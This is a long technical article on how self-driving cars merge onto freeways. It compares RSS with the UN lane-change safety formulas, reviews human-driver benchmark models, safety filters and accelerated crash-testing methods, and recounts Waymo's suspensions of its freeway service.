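Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. The rear driver may accelerate at up to a during that time, then brakes at b_rear or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_front. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

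A car that merges makes itself the front car, so it has to leave this distance for the driver behind. Take a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² during it, braking of 4 m/s² by the following driver and 8 m/s² by the ego car. In the ramp example:

- the following driver covers 16.7 m in half a second, plus 0.25 m from accelerating
- braking from 34.3 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 147.3 m
- the ego car, braking from 25 m/s at 8 m/s², stops in 39.1 m

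The required distance is 16.7 + 0.25 + 147.3 − 39.1, or about 125 m. That is three times what the UN formula gives.

The formula comes with a proof. Suppose the rear car starts at a safe distance, and the distance then falls below the minimum. If the rear driver accelerates by no more than a during the response time and then brakes at b_rear or harder, the two cars can't touch, because the minimum distance is the room this response needs in the worst case. Either the distance becomes safe again or the rear car stops. Both outcomes are safe, so the same argument applies each time the distance falls below the minimum. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated the proof for movement along the road in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

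### Why 40 m and 125 m can both be right

Regulation 79 assumes that the ego car keeps its speed after merging, so the following driver only has to slow from 33.3 to 25 m/s. RSS instead assumes that the ego car may brake as hard as it can to a standstill while the following driver is still accelerating.

The smaller margin is too short to prevent a collision if the ego car makes an emergency stop straight after merging. If the cars are 40 m apart and the ego car stops in 39 m, the following driver has 79 m in which to stop. Even a driver who reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 86 m.

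Regulation 157 deals with this by limiting how the ego car brakes. The ego car may not brake harder than 2 m/s² during the lane change. If the driver behind has too little headway at the end, the ego car may not increase its braking for another two seconds. But both limits have an exception for an imminent collision, and a car ahead that stops suddenly is the most likely reason for the ego car to brake hard. The regulation therefore leaves a risk that lasts a few seconds per merge, until the following driver has dropped back. RSS removes that risk by ruling out most of the gaps. The Intelligent Driver Model overreacts to close merges for much the same reason.

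In dense traffic the difference is even larger. At 25 m/s, a typical gap is 35 m. The merging car takes up 5 m and Regulation 157 requires 25 m behind it, which leaves 5 m in front. RSS requires 58 m behind it. With these settings, the drivers already on the road also break the RSS rule, because they follow at 35 m.

This is the main objection to RSS. A car that insists on a distance nobody else keeps will wait on the ramp until another driver leaves an unusually large gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated it. They wanted a rule that allows agile driving, because an overly defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. Their reply is that the settings control the caution, and that regulators should choose reasonable values for them. The results do depend heavily on the settings:

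| Settings | Ramp example | Dense traffic at 25 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above: follower brakes at 4 m/s², ego car at 8 | 125 m | 58 m |
| Follower takes 1 s to respond | 151 m | 78 m |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² | 76 m | 30 m |
| Both brake at 6 m/s² | 63 m | 17 m |
| Both brake at 8 m/s² | 52 m | 16 m |

The reply works for the formula but only partly for merging. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a robot can respond faster and brake harder than a typical person, which justifies smaller distances when the self-driving car is behind. In a merge, the driver behind is usually a person. Half a second is a quick response for a person, and braking at 8 m/s² is an emergency stop. Assuming these values makes RSS practical on a busy ramp, but RSS was meant to avoid relying on them.

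They also defend RSS by comparing it with a stricter standard of care, under which a car may change lanes only if everyone else could carry on as they were without a collision. They call this standard over-cautious, and on crowded streets it probably is. On the example ramp, though, it is more permissive than RSS. If the ego car accelerates at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 17 m even if the following driver never reacts, so a 40 m gap is ample.

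A fixed minimum distance can work in dense traffic if other drivers cooperate. The rules apply when the merging car crosses the line, so it can signal, wait for the driver behind it in the target lane to open the gap, and then cross. Regulation 157 allows a lane change to begin when there is enough space or the car expects there to be enough shortly. But even a cooperative driver needs about nine seconds to widen a 35 m gap to 55 m with gentle speed changes, and a system under Regulation 79 has to abandon the lane change after five seconds.

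### Measuring the margin afterwards

The formulas predict whether a merge will be safe. Researchers who study recorded traffic often measure what happened instead, using post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another arriving there. A value near zero means the second vehicle only just missed the first.

The ego car is fully in the lane 3 seconds after it starts to move over. A following driver who has held 33.3 m/s is then 15 m behind its rear bumper and reaches the spot where the bumper was 0.45 seconds later. A driver who has braked gently from the start is 24 m behind and takes 0.9 seconds to reach that spot. One who has been speeding up takes only 0.3 seconds.

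A planner can't use post-encroachment time directly, because nobody knows its value until the second car has arrived. If the following driver brakes hard, the time also increases, and the merge looks safer than if the driver had hardly reacted. The following driver's braking is a better indicator of how assertive a merge was, and the UN formula limits that braking.

### What a careful driver behind would do

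Both the UN formula and RSS assume that the following driver responds well enough. Regulation 157 also has to describe such a driver, because when somebody cuts in front of a self-driving car, the car must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" would. The regulation offers two mathematical models of that driver as guidance. If the model driver would have avoided a crash, the crash counts as preventable and the self-driving car is expected to avoid it.

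In both models, the self-driving car is the one behind, but the models apply just as well when a self-driving car merges in front of a human driver.

The older model uses thresholds. The driver starts to perceive a lane change once the other car has drifted more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to move to the brake. The driver then brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and the braking builds up to about 7.6 m/s² in 0.6 seconds.

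The other is the fuzzy safety model, which brakes in proportion to the danger. It first checks whether the other car is drifting over quickly enough for the two paths to meet. Then it calculates two distances:

safe distance = v × 0.75 s + v² ÷ (2 × 4 m/s²) − u² ÷ (2 × b) + 2 m

unsafe distance = v × 0.75 s + v² ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) − u² ÷ (2 × b)

Here v is the following driver's speed, u is the speed of the car cutting in, and b is the hardest that car can brake. The structure is almost the same as in RSS. When the gap is larger than the safe distance plus 2 m, the model doesn't brake. When the gap is smaller than the unsafe distance plus 2 m, it brakes at 4 m/s², the rate set as comfortable. In between, braking rises steadily from zero to 4 m/s² as the gap shrinks. The model uses a second pair of distances, which depend on the closing speed, to detect an imminent crash and raise the braking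 to as much as 6 m/s².

With b at 7 m/s², the ramp example gives a safe distance of 121 m, close to the 125 m from RSS, and an unsafe distance of 73 m. Neither distance is a hard limit on merging in the model. If the ego car merged 100 m ahead, the model driver would brake at about 1.9 m/s². If it merged 40 m ahead, the driver would brake at 4 m/s² and still be about 24 m behind when the speeds matched.

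In the threshold model, the time to collision for the same merge is 4.8 seconds, so the driver does nothing for another 2.8 seconds, then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s² and ends up about 10 m behind. Both modeled drivers avoid the crash, so an approval authority would treat the merge as preventable under either model. But the person in the following car would experience emergency braking under the threshold model, compared with an easy slowdown under the other.

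### A test of the two model drivers

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) compared both models with real drivers in near-crashes. They used a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their usual routes for up to three years. From its recordings they reconstructed 38 events in which another car cut in and the driver behind had to brake suddenly. They then removed the driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed and let each model take over.

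| | Threshold model | Fuzzy safety model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Braked earlier than the person | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the person | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, and the threshold model failed to prevent three of those crashes. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly. The model's delay is the same whether a car drifts over or swerves, which Olleja and colleagues consider a likely cause of these failures.

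The fuzzy model reacted more than 2 seconds before the person in five events, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Because it may already have slowed for a harmless wobble, it may classify crashes as preventable that no attentive person could prevent, which would hold self-driving cars to an unreasonably strict standard. The threshold model has the opposite fault, so a car could pass despite crashing where people don't. Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them.

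The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the human drivers, because a near-crash is by definition an event in which somebody avoided the crash. Their record of no crashes in 38 events was therefore guaranteed. The researchers also left out distracted drivers and drivers who steered away instead of braking. They argue that future tests should include crashes as well, which seems right. Probably few of the events were ramp merges, since only 50 of the 682 near-crashes in the original pool involved a merging vehicle.

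In 63% of the events, the person started to brake while the other car was still entirely in its own lane. This supports the UN lane-change formula, which allows 0.4 seconds for a driver to react after the merging car crosses the line. That looks short compared with ordinary reaction times, but it is more plausible if attentive drivers react to the car's drift before it crosses. It is far too short for drivers who aren't looking.

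### Enforcing a margin while driving

RSS is suited to use as a safety filter, meaning that the car recalculates the formula many times a second and overrides any move that breaks it. For each nearby vehicle, the filter works out the highest acceleration that keeps the distance safe, and then applies the lowest of these limits. This works only because the limits never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if the front car had a duty to speed up when another car approached from behind, it could have to accelerate for one car and brake for another, so RSS gives it no such duty.

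Filters that use reachable sets make fewer assumptions about what other drivers intend. The reachable set is every position a vehicle could get to within a given time, given limits on how hard it can accelerate, brake and steer. The filter calculates this region for each nearby vehicle and rejects a path if the ego car would overlap any of these regions. It also requires a fallback, such as a path that returns to the ramp and stops before the lane ends. On the example ramp, stopping from 25 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 78 m, so a car that holds its speed can use that fallback only during the first 2.9 seconds.

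The region grows quickly with time. Suppose the following driver could accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the ego car merges and holds its speed:

| Time from the start | Smallest possible gap |
| --- | --- |
| 0 s | 40 m |
| 1 s | 31 m |
| 2 s | 19 m |
| 3 s | 6 m |
| 3.4 s | 0 m |

A filter that looks 3 seconds ahead allows this merge, and one that looks 4 seconds ahead rejects it. To allow merges at all, designers usually have to assume that drivers begin to make room once a car is in front of them, which again raises the question of how hard those drivers may have to brake.

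A control barrier function works from the margin itself. Call the margin h, for instance the gap to the car ahead minus the distance the ego car covers in one second. The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

The constant k sets how early the filter intervenes. The smaller the margin h gets, the more slowly the rule allows it to shrink, so h can approach zero but never cross it. Suppose the ego car has merged at 25 m/s behind a car doing 22 m/s, with k at 0.5 per second. If the gap is 35 m, h is 10 m and the ego car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². If the gap is 27 m, h is only 2 m and the ego car must brake at 2 m/s² or harder. The filter changes the planner's chosen acceleration only as much as the rule requires, so it leaves that acceleration unchanged when there is plenty of room.

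This works well for the gap in front, which the ego car controls with its brakes. For the gap behind, the ego car can only speed up or stay out of the lane, and the rest depends on the following driver.

### When other drivers break the assumptions

The guarantees hold only if their assumptions do. If the car in front brakes harder than b_front, the RSS proof fails, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, if the car ahead is suddenly 10 m/s slower and no margin is left, the example control barrier function rule requires braking of 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. Designers can avoid this by keeping a larger margin, but that makes the car more cautious again. All these filters also depend on correct measurements of the other car's position and speed.

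A car in the middle lane with vehicles on every side can't stop any of them from hitting it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that forbidding such positions would mean "staying in the parking lot". RSS is therefore meant to ensure only that the self-driving car won't cause a crash. A car that follows every rule can still be in a crash, and crash records are needed to measure how often that happens.

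In a merge, the assumption most likely to fail is that the following driver is watching. In the ramp example, the UN formula leaves 25 m to spare if the driver responds promptly, but a driver who looks away loses 8.3 m of that every second. If that driver starts to brake at 3 m/s² more than 3.4 seconds after the ego car crosses the line, the cars collide. The 125 m from RSS would allow the driver more than 13 seconds to start braking.

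If the lane ahead is clear, the ego car can make up for this by accelerating to the traffic's speed from the start, even if the driver never looks up. If it first holds its speed to see whether the driver slows, it has about 2.7 seconds before accelerating at 2 m/s² is no longer enough.

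## How are the rare merges that end in crashes found in testing?

A safety margin can fail when the following driver looks away, speeds up or reacts late. Ordinary test driving hardly ever includes such a failure, so testers have to make these failures happen more often than they would on the road.

### How rare a merge crash is

Figures in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) allow a rough estimate of how often lane changes end in crashes for human drivers. The US has between 240,000 and 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year, and Americans drove 2.99 trillion miles in 2013, which works out to one crash every 5 to 12 million miles. Ordinary people driving sensor-equipped sedans around Ann Arbor, Michigan, had a slower car move in front of them about once every 7.6 miles. Roughly one in 0.6 to 1.6 million such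 encounters therefore ends in a reported crash.

The estimate combines national crash counts with driving data from around one city, so it gives only the order of magnitude. It also leaves out unreported crashes. According to a national study cited in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those with non-fatal injuries are never reported to the police. The true rate could easily be twice the estimate.

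Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, analyzed 2023 police reports for freeways in five US urban areas. Sideways crashes between vehicles made up 20 to 35% of reported freeway crashes, but only 8 to 21% of fatal ones. This is the category closest to merging, though it doesn't separate merges at ramps from other lane changes. When a following driver hits the back of a car that has just merged, the crash may be counted as front-to-rear, the largest category at 45 to 53%.

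Differences in rates this low take a very long time to show up in real driving. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that a self-driving fleet with 25% fewer police-reported freeway crashes than human drivers would need 21 to 75 million freeway miles to demonstrate the difference. Sideways crashes are three to five times rarer, so demonstrating the same reduction in them would take three to five times as many miles.

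Simulation has the same problem. Suppose a merge has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a crash, and a tester simulates merges at random. The number of crashes varies from one batch to the next by about its own square root. To get the rate right to within about 10%, the tester needs about 100 crashes, because the square root of 100 is 10. That takes 100 million merges. The general formula is:

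number of trials = (z² ÷ e²) × (1 − p) ÷ p

Here p is the chance of a crash, e is the acceptable error as a fraction of p, and z depends on how confident the tester wants to be. The 100 million corresponds to z = 1, or about 68% confidence. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96 and the number rises to 384 million.

A very fast simulator can run enough merges to find the rare crashes. At the speed GigaFlow reached in training, 100 million merges of 250 m each would take about four hours. But that simulator gives the planner exact positions and runs a small network. Complete driving software that processes camera images runs far slower, and tests with a real car on a track can't run faster than real time.

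### Making danger common and weighting it back

Importance sampling estimates the same crash rate from far fewer merges. The tester makes a dangerous behaviour much more common than it is on the road, then gives each resulting crash correspondingly less weight.

Suppose that one following driver in 10,000 speeds up just as the ego car crosses the line, and that the ego car crashes in one out of 100 of those merges. It never crashes with other drivers, so the overall rate is one in a million. The test then works like this:

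1. In the simulator, the tester makes half of the following drivers speed up, instead of one in 10,000.
2. Each merge gets a weight, which is the real probability of the driver's behaviour divided by its probability in the test. For a driver who speeds up, the weight is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. For any other driver, it is 0.9999 ÷ 0.5, or about 2.
3. The tester runs 20,000 merges. About 10,000 include a driver who speeds up, and about 100 of these end in a crash.
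4. The weights of the crashes add up to 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02. Dividing by 20,000 merges gives 0.000001, or one in a million.

The test has 100 crashes to count, as the random one did, but needs 5,000 times fewer merges.

The method works much less well for dangers the tester didn't think of. Suppose the ego car also crashes in one out of a million merges with ordinary drivers, perhaps because its sensors miss a vehicle. The true rate is then two in a million. The test includes only about 10,000 merges with ordinary drivers, so there is a 99% chance that none ends in a crash and the estimate stays at one in a million. In the other 1% of cases, a single crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million.

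The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many batches is correct, but almost every batch gives half the true rate. If the test leaves out a dangerous behaviour altogether, the average is wrong too.

### Cut-ins, two thousand times faster

Zhao and colleagues applied importance sampling to cut-ins, in which a slower car moves in front of the self-driving car. After a merge, the self-driving car is in front instead.

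The researchers started with 403,581 lane changes recorded by the Ann Arbor sedans and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing. For each one, they took the speed of the car changing lanes, the gap, and the time to collision when that car crossed the line. They fitted curves to these numbers, then skewed the curves towards short gaps and short times.

The researchers used the cross-entropy method to find out how far to skew the curves. The computer simulated a batch of lane changes, 500 at a time for crashes, picked out those that went wrong, shifted the curves towards them, and repeated the process with a new batch. The search mainly shortened the gaps for near misses and the time to collision for crashes, because time to collision triggered the simulated car's emergency brake.

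The car was a computer model with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking based on a 2011 Volvo. These are the distances needed to estimate each rate to within 20%, with 80% confidence:

| Event | Ordinary driving | Accelerated test | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict (the cars come too close) | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 times |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 times |
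| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 times |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of this speedup. For conflicts, the accelerated test took 364 lane changes, 16 times fewer than the 5,900 that random sampling would take. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from skipping the uneventful miles between lane changes, which a tester could do without importance sampling by simulating lane changes back to back.

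The crash figures imply that the simulated car would crash about once in 150,000 cut-ins, 4 to 11 times the rough human rate above. The modelled car may have been worse than a person, but the simulation's setup could also explain much of the difference. The car could brake but not steer, the other car held a constant speed, and the fitted curves allowed gaps as short as 0.1 m.

### Dense reinforcement learning

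Zhao and colleagues needed only three numbers, drawn once, to describe a cut-in. On a longer drive, several drivers make choices many times a second, and the run's weight is the product of the weights for all those choices. If the test doubles the probability of what happens at each of 20 steps, the run has a weight of (½)²⁰, or about one millionth. Other runs get much larger weights, and a few of them can dominate the estimate.

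*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) deals with this by altering only a few of the simulated drivers' choices, so only a few weights differ from 1. Nearly all the drivers behave as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the most dangerously placed driver makes a hostile move, such as cutting in, with a probability set by a neural network.

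The network learns these probabilities by reinforcement learning, with a reward for making the final estimate less variable. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles here because the few informative time steps are lost among the many in which almost nothing happens. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the time steps with no danger and joined up the rest, which is why they call the method "dense". In a simpler exercise, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

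They required an estimate within 30% of the crash rate:

| Test | Random tests needed | Tests with the trained traffic | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-lane highway, 400 m (simulated) | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km (simulated) | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout (simulated) | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
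| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the first test, crashes were about 20,000 times more common than in natural traffic, and weighting brought the estimated crash rate back to the natural rate.

The last two rows come from a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on closed tracks. All the traffic around it was virtual, with no real drivers, and the researchers added it to the images from the car's camera. The trial shows that the method can test a physical car, with its real brakes and steering, in a practical number of runs.

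### What the method found in 2026

Two papers from October 2026 propose a safety test based on this, to be run by an independent body. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) mixes natural and hostile behaviour for the chosen driver. The natural share limits how large a weight can become when an unexpected move causes a crash, which protects against errors in the estimate of which moves are dangerous.

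In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the test to a newer version of Autoware in a simulated town with a 30 mph (48 km/h) speed limit. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The car also stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and Autoware's developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it.

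Before it was tested in random traffic, the car faced 14 set situations. The one closest to a merge was joining a roundabout with cars already on it, and the car collided in 6.7% of those runs. It never collided when another car cut in front of it, but it overreacted in 81% of those cases. On a highway, this would endanger the driver behind.

The new estimate is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. Feng and colleagues' figures for the urban track imply about 1.4 crashes per million tests. The 2026 rate is at least hundreds of times higher, unless each test was only a few metres long. The software version, the route and the simulated traffic all differed, and any of these could explain part of the gap. An estimate with a stated error of 30% can differ from the rate in another setting by much more than 30%.

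### Searching for failures without counting them

An engineer who wants to fix a planner may care more about how it fails than how often. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure such as a collision (*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2019).

Suppose the following driver makes one choice each second, and holds speed with probability 0.90, eases off with 0.08 and speeds up with 0.02. Say two sequences end in a crash:

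| First second | Second | Third | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| speeds up | speeds up | speeds up | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008 |
| eases off | speeds up | speeds up | 0.08 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000032 |

The search returns the second sequence, which is four times as probable. It is also more useful to an engineer, because the driver first appears to be yielding.

If a driver has three choices each second, a computer can check all 27 possible sequences over three seconds. But in the traffic that Feng and colleagues simulated, each driver had 33 possible moves every tenth of a second, which gives more than 10⁴⁵ sequences for one driver over three seconds. Because that is too many to check, adaptive stress testing uses a guided search or reinforcement learning. A program controls the car's surroundings and gets a higher reward for causing failures that require fewer improbable events.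 *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) tested a version of this method on a car with noisy sensors at a pedestrian crossing, so its evidence that the method works doesn't come from merges.

The probability of the most likely crash is a very poor guide to the overall crash rate, because a failure can happen in countless slightly different ways. If the most likely crash has a one-in-a-billion chance, and 1,000 variations each have half that chance, the total probability is about 500 times higher.

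Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the search also tends to produce crashes that no car could have avoided and keeps finding the same kinds of failure. They reduced both problems by building knowledge about driving into the search. For merges, a rule such as RSS could steer the search away from crashes in which the ego car had kept the required distance.

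Adversarial scenario generation is a broader name for methods that make the traffic as difficult as possible. *VP-AutoTest*, a Chinese system that combines real and virtual vehicles, makes the surrounding cars more aggressive when the tested car is coping well. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) reports that the share of hazardous events, those with a time to collision below 2.5 seconds, rose from 2.64% to 5.80% in tests. The increase reflects how aggressive the algorithm made the surrounding cars, so 5.80% is not an estimate of the rate on real roads.

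Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, started from reconstructed crashes in China and tested Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. The search found 96.8% of the cases in which the car would crash, far more than random testing did. This is a good result for debugging, but the percentage counts every case equally, whether it arises every day or once in a century.

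### Merges that go wrong in steps

In tests designed to cause crashes, Feng and colleagues found three instructive examples on a three-lane highway. In the first, the self-driving car swerved away from a car cutting in and hit one in the next lane. In the second, one car cut in from the front right, another moved over from behind on the left, and a third accelerated from behind on the right, leaving the self-driving car nowhere to go. In the third, a car cut in and made the self-driving car brake, which gave another car room for a lane change 2.8 seconds later that ended in a crash.

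In all three, the danger built up from everyday moves, and the same can happen on a ramp. In the simplest case, the following driver speeds up, which in the earlier ramp example leaves less than a second to prevent a crash. Two other cases involve more steps.

In one rare type of merge crash, two cars enter the same gap from opposite sides, one from the ramp and one from the lane beyond. At 25 m/s, a 55 m gap satisfies the one-second rule for either car alone. With both cars in it, only 45 m remains, so even if they are evenly spaced, each of the three spaces is 15 m, or 0.6 seconds. If they arrive side by side, they collide. A planner that checks only vehicles already in the target lane treats the gap as empty until the other car crosses the line.

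In the 100-Car Study, a US project that recorded everyday driving, drivers who got into a near-crash after beginning a lane change did so an average of only 2.3 seconds later, according to NHTSA.

The other is a late abort. Suppose the following driver slows down, and the ego car starts to merge after 2 seconds, still travelling at 25 m/s, but then the driver speeds up again. If the planner aborts at 4 seconds, the ego car has 50 m of its lane left and must brake at 6.25 m/s² to stop before the end. If it aborts at 5 seconds, the car has 25 m left and would need to brake at 12.5 m/s², more than an ordinary car can achieve. Each decision may have looked reasonable at the time, so a test that checks one decision at a time could miss this failure.

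### How realistic are the simulated drivers?

The accuracy of a simulated crash rate depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. When Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, they mean that the accelerated test gives the same average result as their simulated natural traffic. If that traffic is unrealistic, both results are wrong in the same way. In the importance-sampling example, if one real driver in 2,000 speeds up instead of the assumed one in 10,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, however many merges the tester runs.

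*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticizes rare-event methods for commonly relying on simplified models of traffic. It instead changes the entire paths of surrounding vehicles, with a penalty that grows as their driving departs from normal. The penalty should make the failures more believable, but it doesn't establish how often they happen.

Recorded traffic is the most direct source of realism. The US Highway 101 recordings used to test the leader-follower planner belong to NGSIM, a US government collection. The German drone recordings used to test the planner with 22 driver types belong to highD, and a later German set, exiD, concentrates on highway entrances and exits. These recordings show which gaps people accept and how they brake in ordinary merges. Replaying them in a test is less realistic, because the recorded drivers never respond to the ego car.

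Records of ordinary driving also contain few crashes, if any. The Ann Arbor sedans covered 1.3 million miles. At one reported lane-change crash every 5 to 12 million miles, about 0.1 to 0.3 crashes would be expected over that distance. Researchers therefore have to estimate the crash rate by extending curves fitted to ordinary driving into a range where they have almost no data.

Rule-based drivers do respond, but they often make merging too easy. A driver that follows the Intelligent Driver Model, for example, never looks away and never speeds up to keep another car out. Simulated drivers can also be worse than real ones at avoiding crashes. In Feng and colleagues' traffic, no driver can brake harder than 4 m/s². In the ramp example, a driver who starts to brake one second after the ego car is fully in the lane must brake at about 5.2 m/s², so this simulation would record a crash that most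 real cars could avoid. Simulations whose drivers can't steer to avoid a crash can also record avoidable crashes, since drivers in the 100-Car Study escaped most near-crashes by braking and steering together.

Simulated drivers controlled by neural networks, like those in nuPlan-R, can learn more of this variety and behave more realistically. Language models are less promising so far, because their crash rates in the merging experiment depended heavily on the model and the instructions it was given.

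The best evidence of realism comes from the simulated town in the 2026 safety test. Its human-like drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data, and the mix of crash types was similar to Ann Arbor's. But some of this agreement is by design, because Liu and colleagues built the traffic to follow real distributions, especially for dangerous events. They also had no real data for checking the town's traffic density and speeds. If the Michigan figure counts only reported crashes, real drivers may crash more often than the simulated ones.

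More importantly, the comparison covers slow city streets and crashes between simulated humans, not how a highway driver responds to a self-driving car merging from a ramp. A more relevant test would compare simulated and real drivers behind the merging car, at the same ramp and from the same starting positions, and measure how often each group slows, holds speed or speeds up.

Even an imperfect simulator can help compare two versions of a planner. If both crash only when the following driver speeds up, simulating that behaviour too often or too rarely changes both crash rates by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But if one version crashes with drivers who speed up and the other with drivers who aren't looking, the ranking depends on how common each kind of driver is, and the tester needs accurate data on real drivers.

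## What has happened with self-driving cars on real freeways?

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It withdrew them twice within a year, and they were still suspended at the end of November 2026. Waymo and its regulators attributed both withdrawals to closed lanes, and the second also to a police blockade. Neither blamed a failure to negotiate a merge with another driver, so this record is weaker evidence about merging than the headlines suggest.

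### Who decides how assertive the car is

For years the usual complaint about Waymo was that its cars were too timid. In 2018, for example, one of its minivans failed to join an Arizona freeway. By late 2025 some people in San Francisco were complaining that the cars were too aggressive. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes two Waymos zigzagging in a two-lane tunnel as they changed lanes at the same time. Sophia Yen, a startup founder who was driving behind them, compared the car to "an aggressive, New York taxi driver".

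The change was deliberate. Waymo said that December that it was making its cars "confidently assertive", because passive cars disrupt the traffic around them. In the payoff game from earlier, this amounts to charging the ego car for waiting. With the original payoffs, the ego car should merge only if the chance that the driver will yield is above 0.875. Now subtract 3 from both payoffs for waiting, to stand for the queue that builds up behind a hesitant car:

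23p − 20 > (1 − p) − 3, so p > 0.75

A planner that has seen the driver slow once, and so puts the chance of yielding at 0.86, now merges where it used to wait. Even if that belief is accurate, about one of those merges in seven will be in front of a driver who didn't mean to yield. This kind of assertiveness is only as safe as the estimate behind it and the car's ability to back out. (The numbers are invented, and Waymo may have changed something else entirely, such as how briskly its cars move into a gap.)

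Yen describes a city tunnel, where a car has more time to back out of a maneuver than on a freeway. Yen also doesn't mention whether anybody had to brake, which would matter most for safety.

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, lets the driver choose among several driving profiles. In the one called "Mad Max", the car drives faster and changes lanes more often than in the calmer ones. The person in the merging car therefore makes part of the decision about when to change lanes, while the following driver, who has to brake, has no say in it. Under the UN rules, an assisted lane change may not make the following driver brake harder than 3 m/s², whatever the person in the merging car prefers.

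In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. Xinhua's article, which the Chinese portal Sina reposted as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), mentions 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes in which 23 people were hurt. Some of the cars had run red lights, and others had changed lanes into oncoming traffic. The inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, after which the agency can seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable safety risk. A similar inquiry, opened in October 2024, covered about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility.

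That is about one report for every 50,000 cars, but it isn't a failure rate, because most drivers who catch a mistake in time never report it. A wrong-way lane change also differs from a bad merge, because the car may have judged the surrounding traffic correctly and still been wrong about whether it could use the lane at all. Most of Waymo's freeway problems were also errors about whether the car could use a lane.

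### Waymo's first year of freeway service

Engineers had long expected freeways to be the easy part of self-driving. Cars from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, could drive on freeways under an employee's supervision by 2013, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) quotes Andrew Hawkins of The Verge, who writes that the opposite has happened, with Waymo driving millions of miles in cities but repeatedly having trouble on interstates.

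Waymo gave freeway rides to employees, journalists and other guests for more than a year before launching the service, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The company also tested on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, including system failures, crashes and the transitions between freeways and surface streets. The service began in California and Arizona. By November 2026 it covered five of Waymo's 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

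The spring dates in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form Waymo filled in. The dates of the October and November closed-lane incidents come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides to the public |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Waymo cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, once on the first date and five times on the second |
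| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 25 June | Freeway driving starts to resume after a software update |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | A Waymo tries to get past a police traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three cars enter closed lanes |
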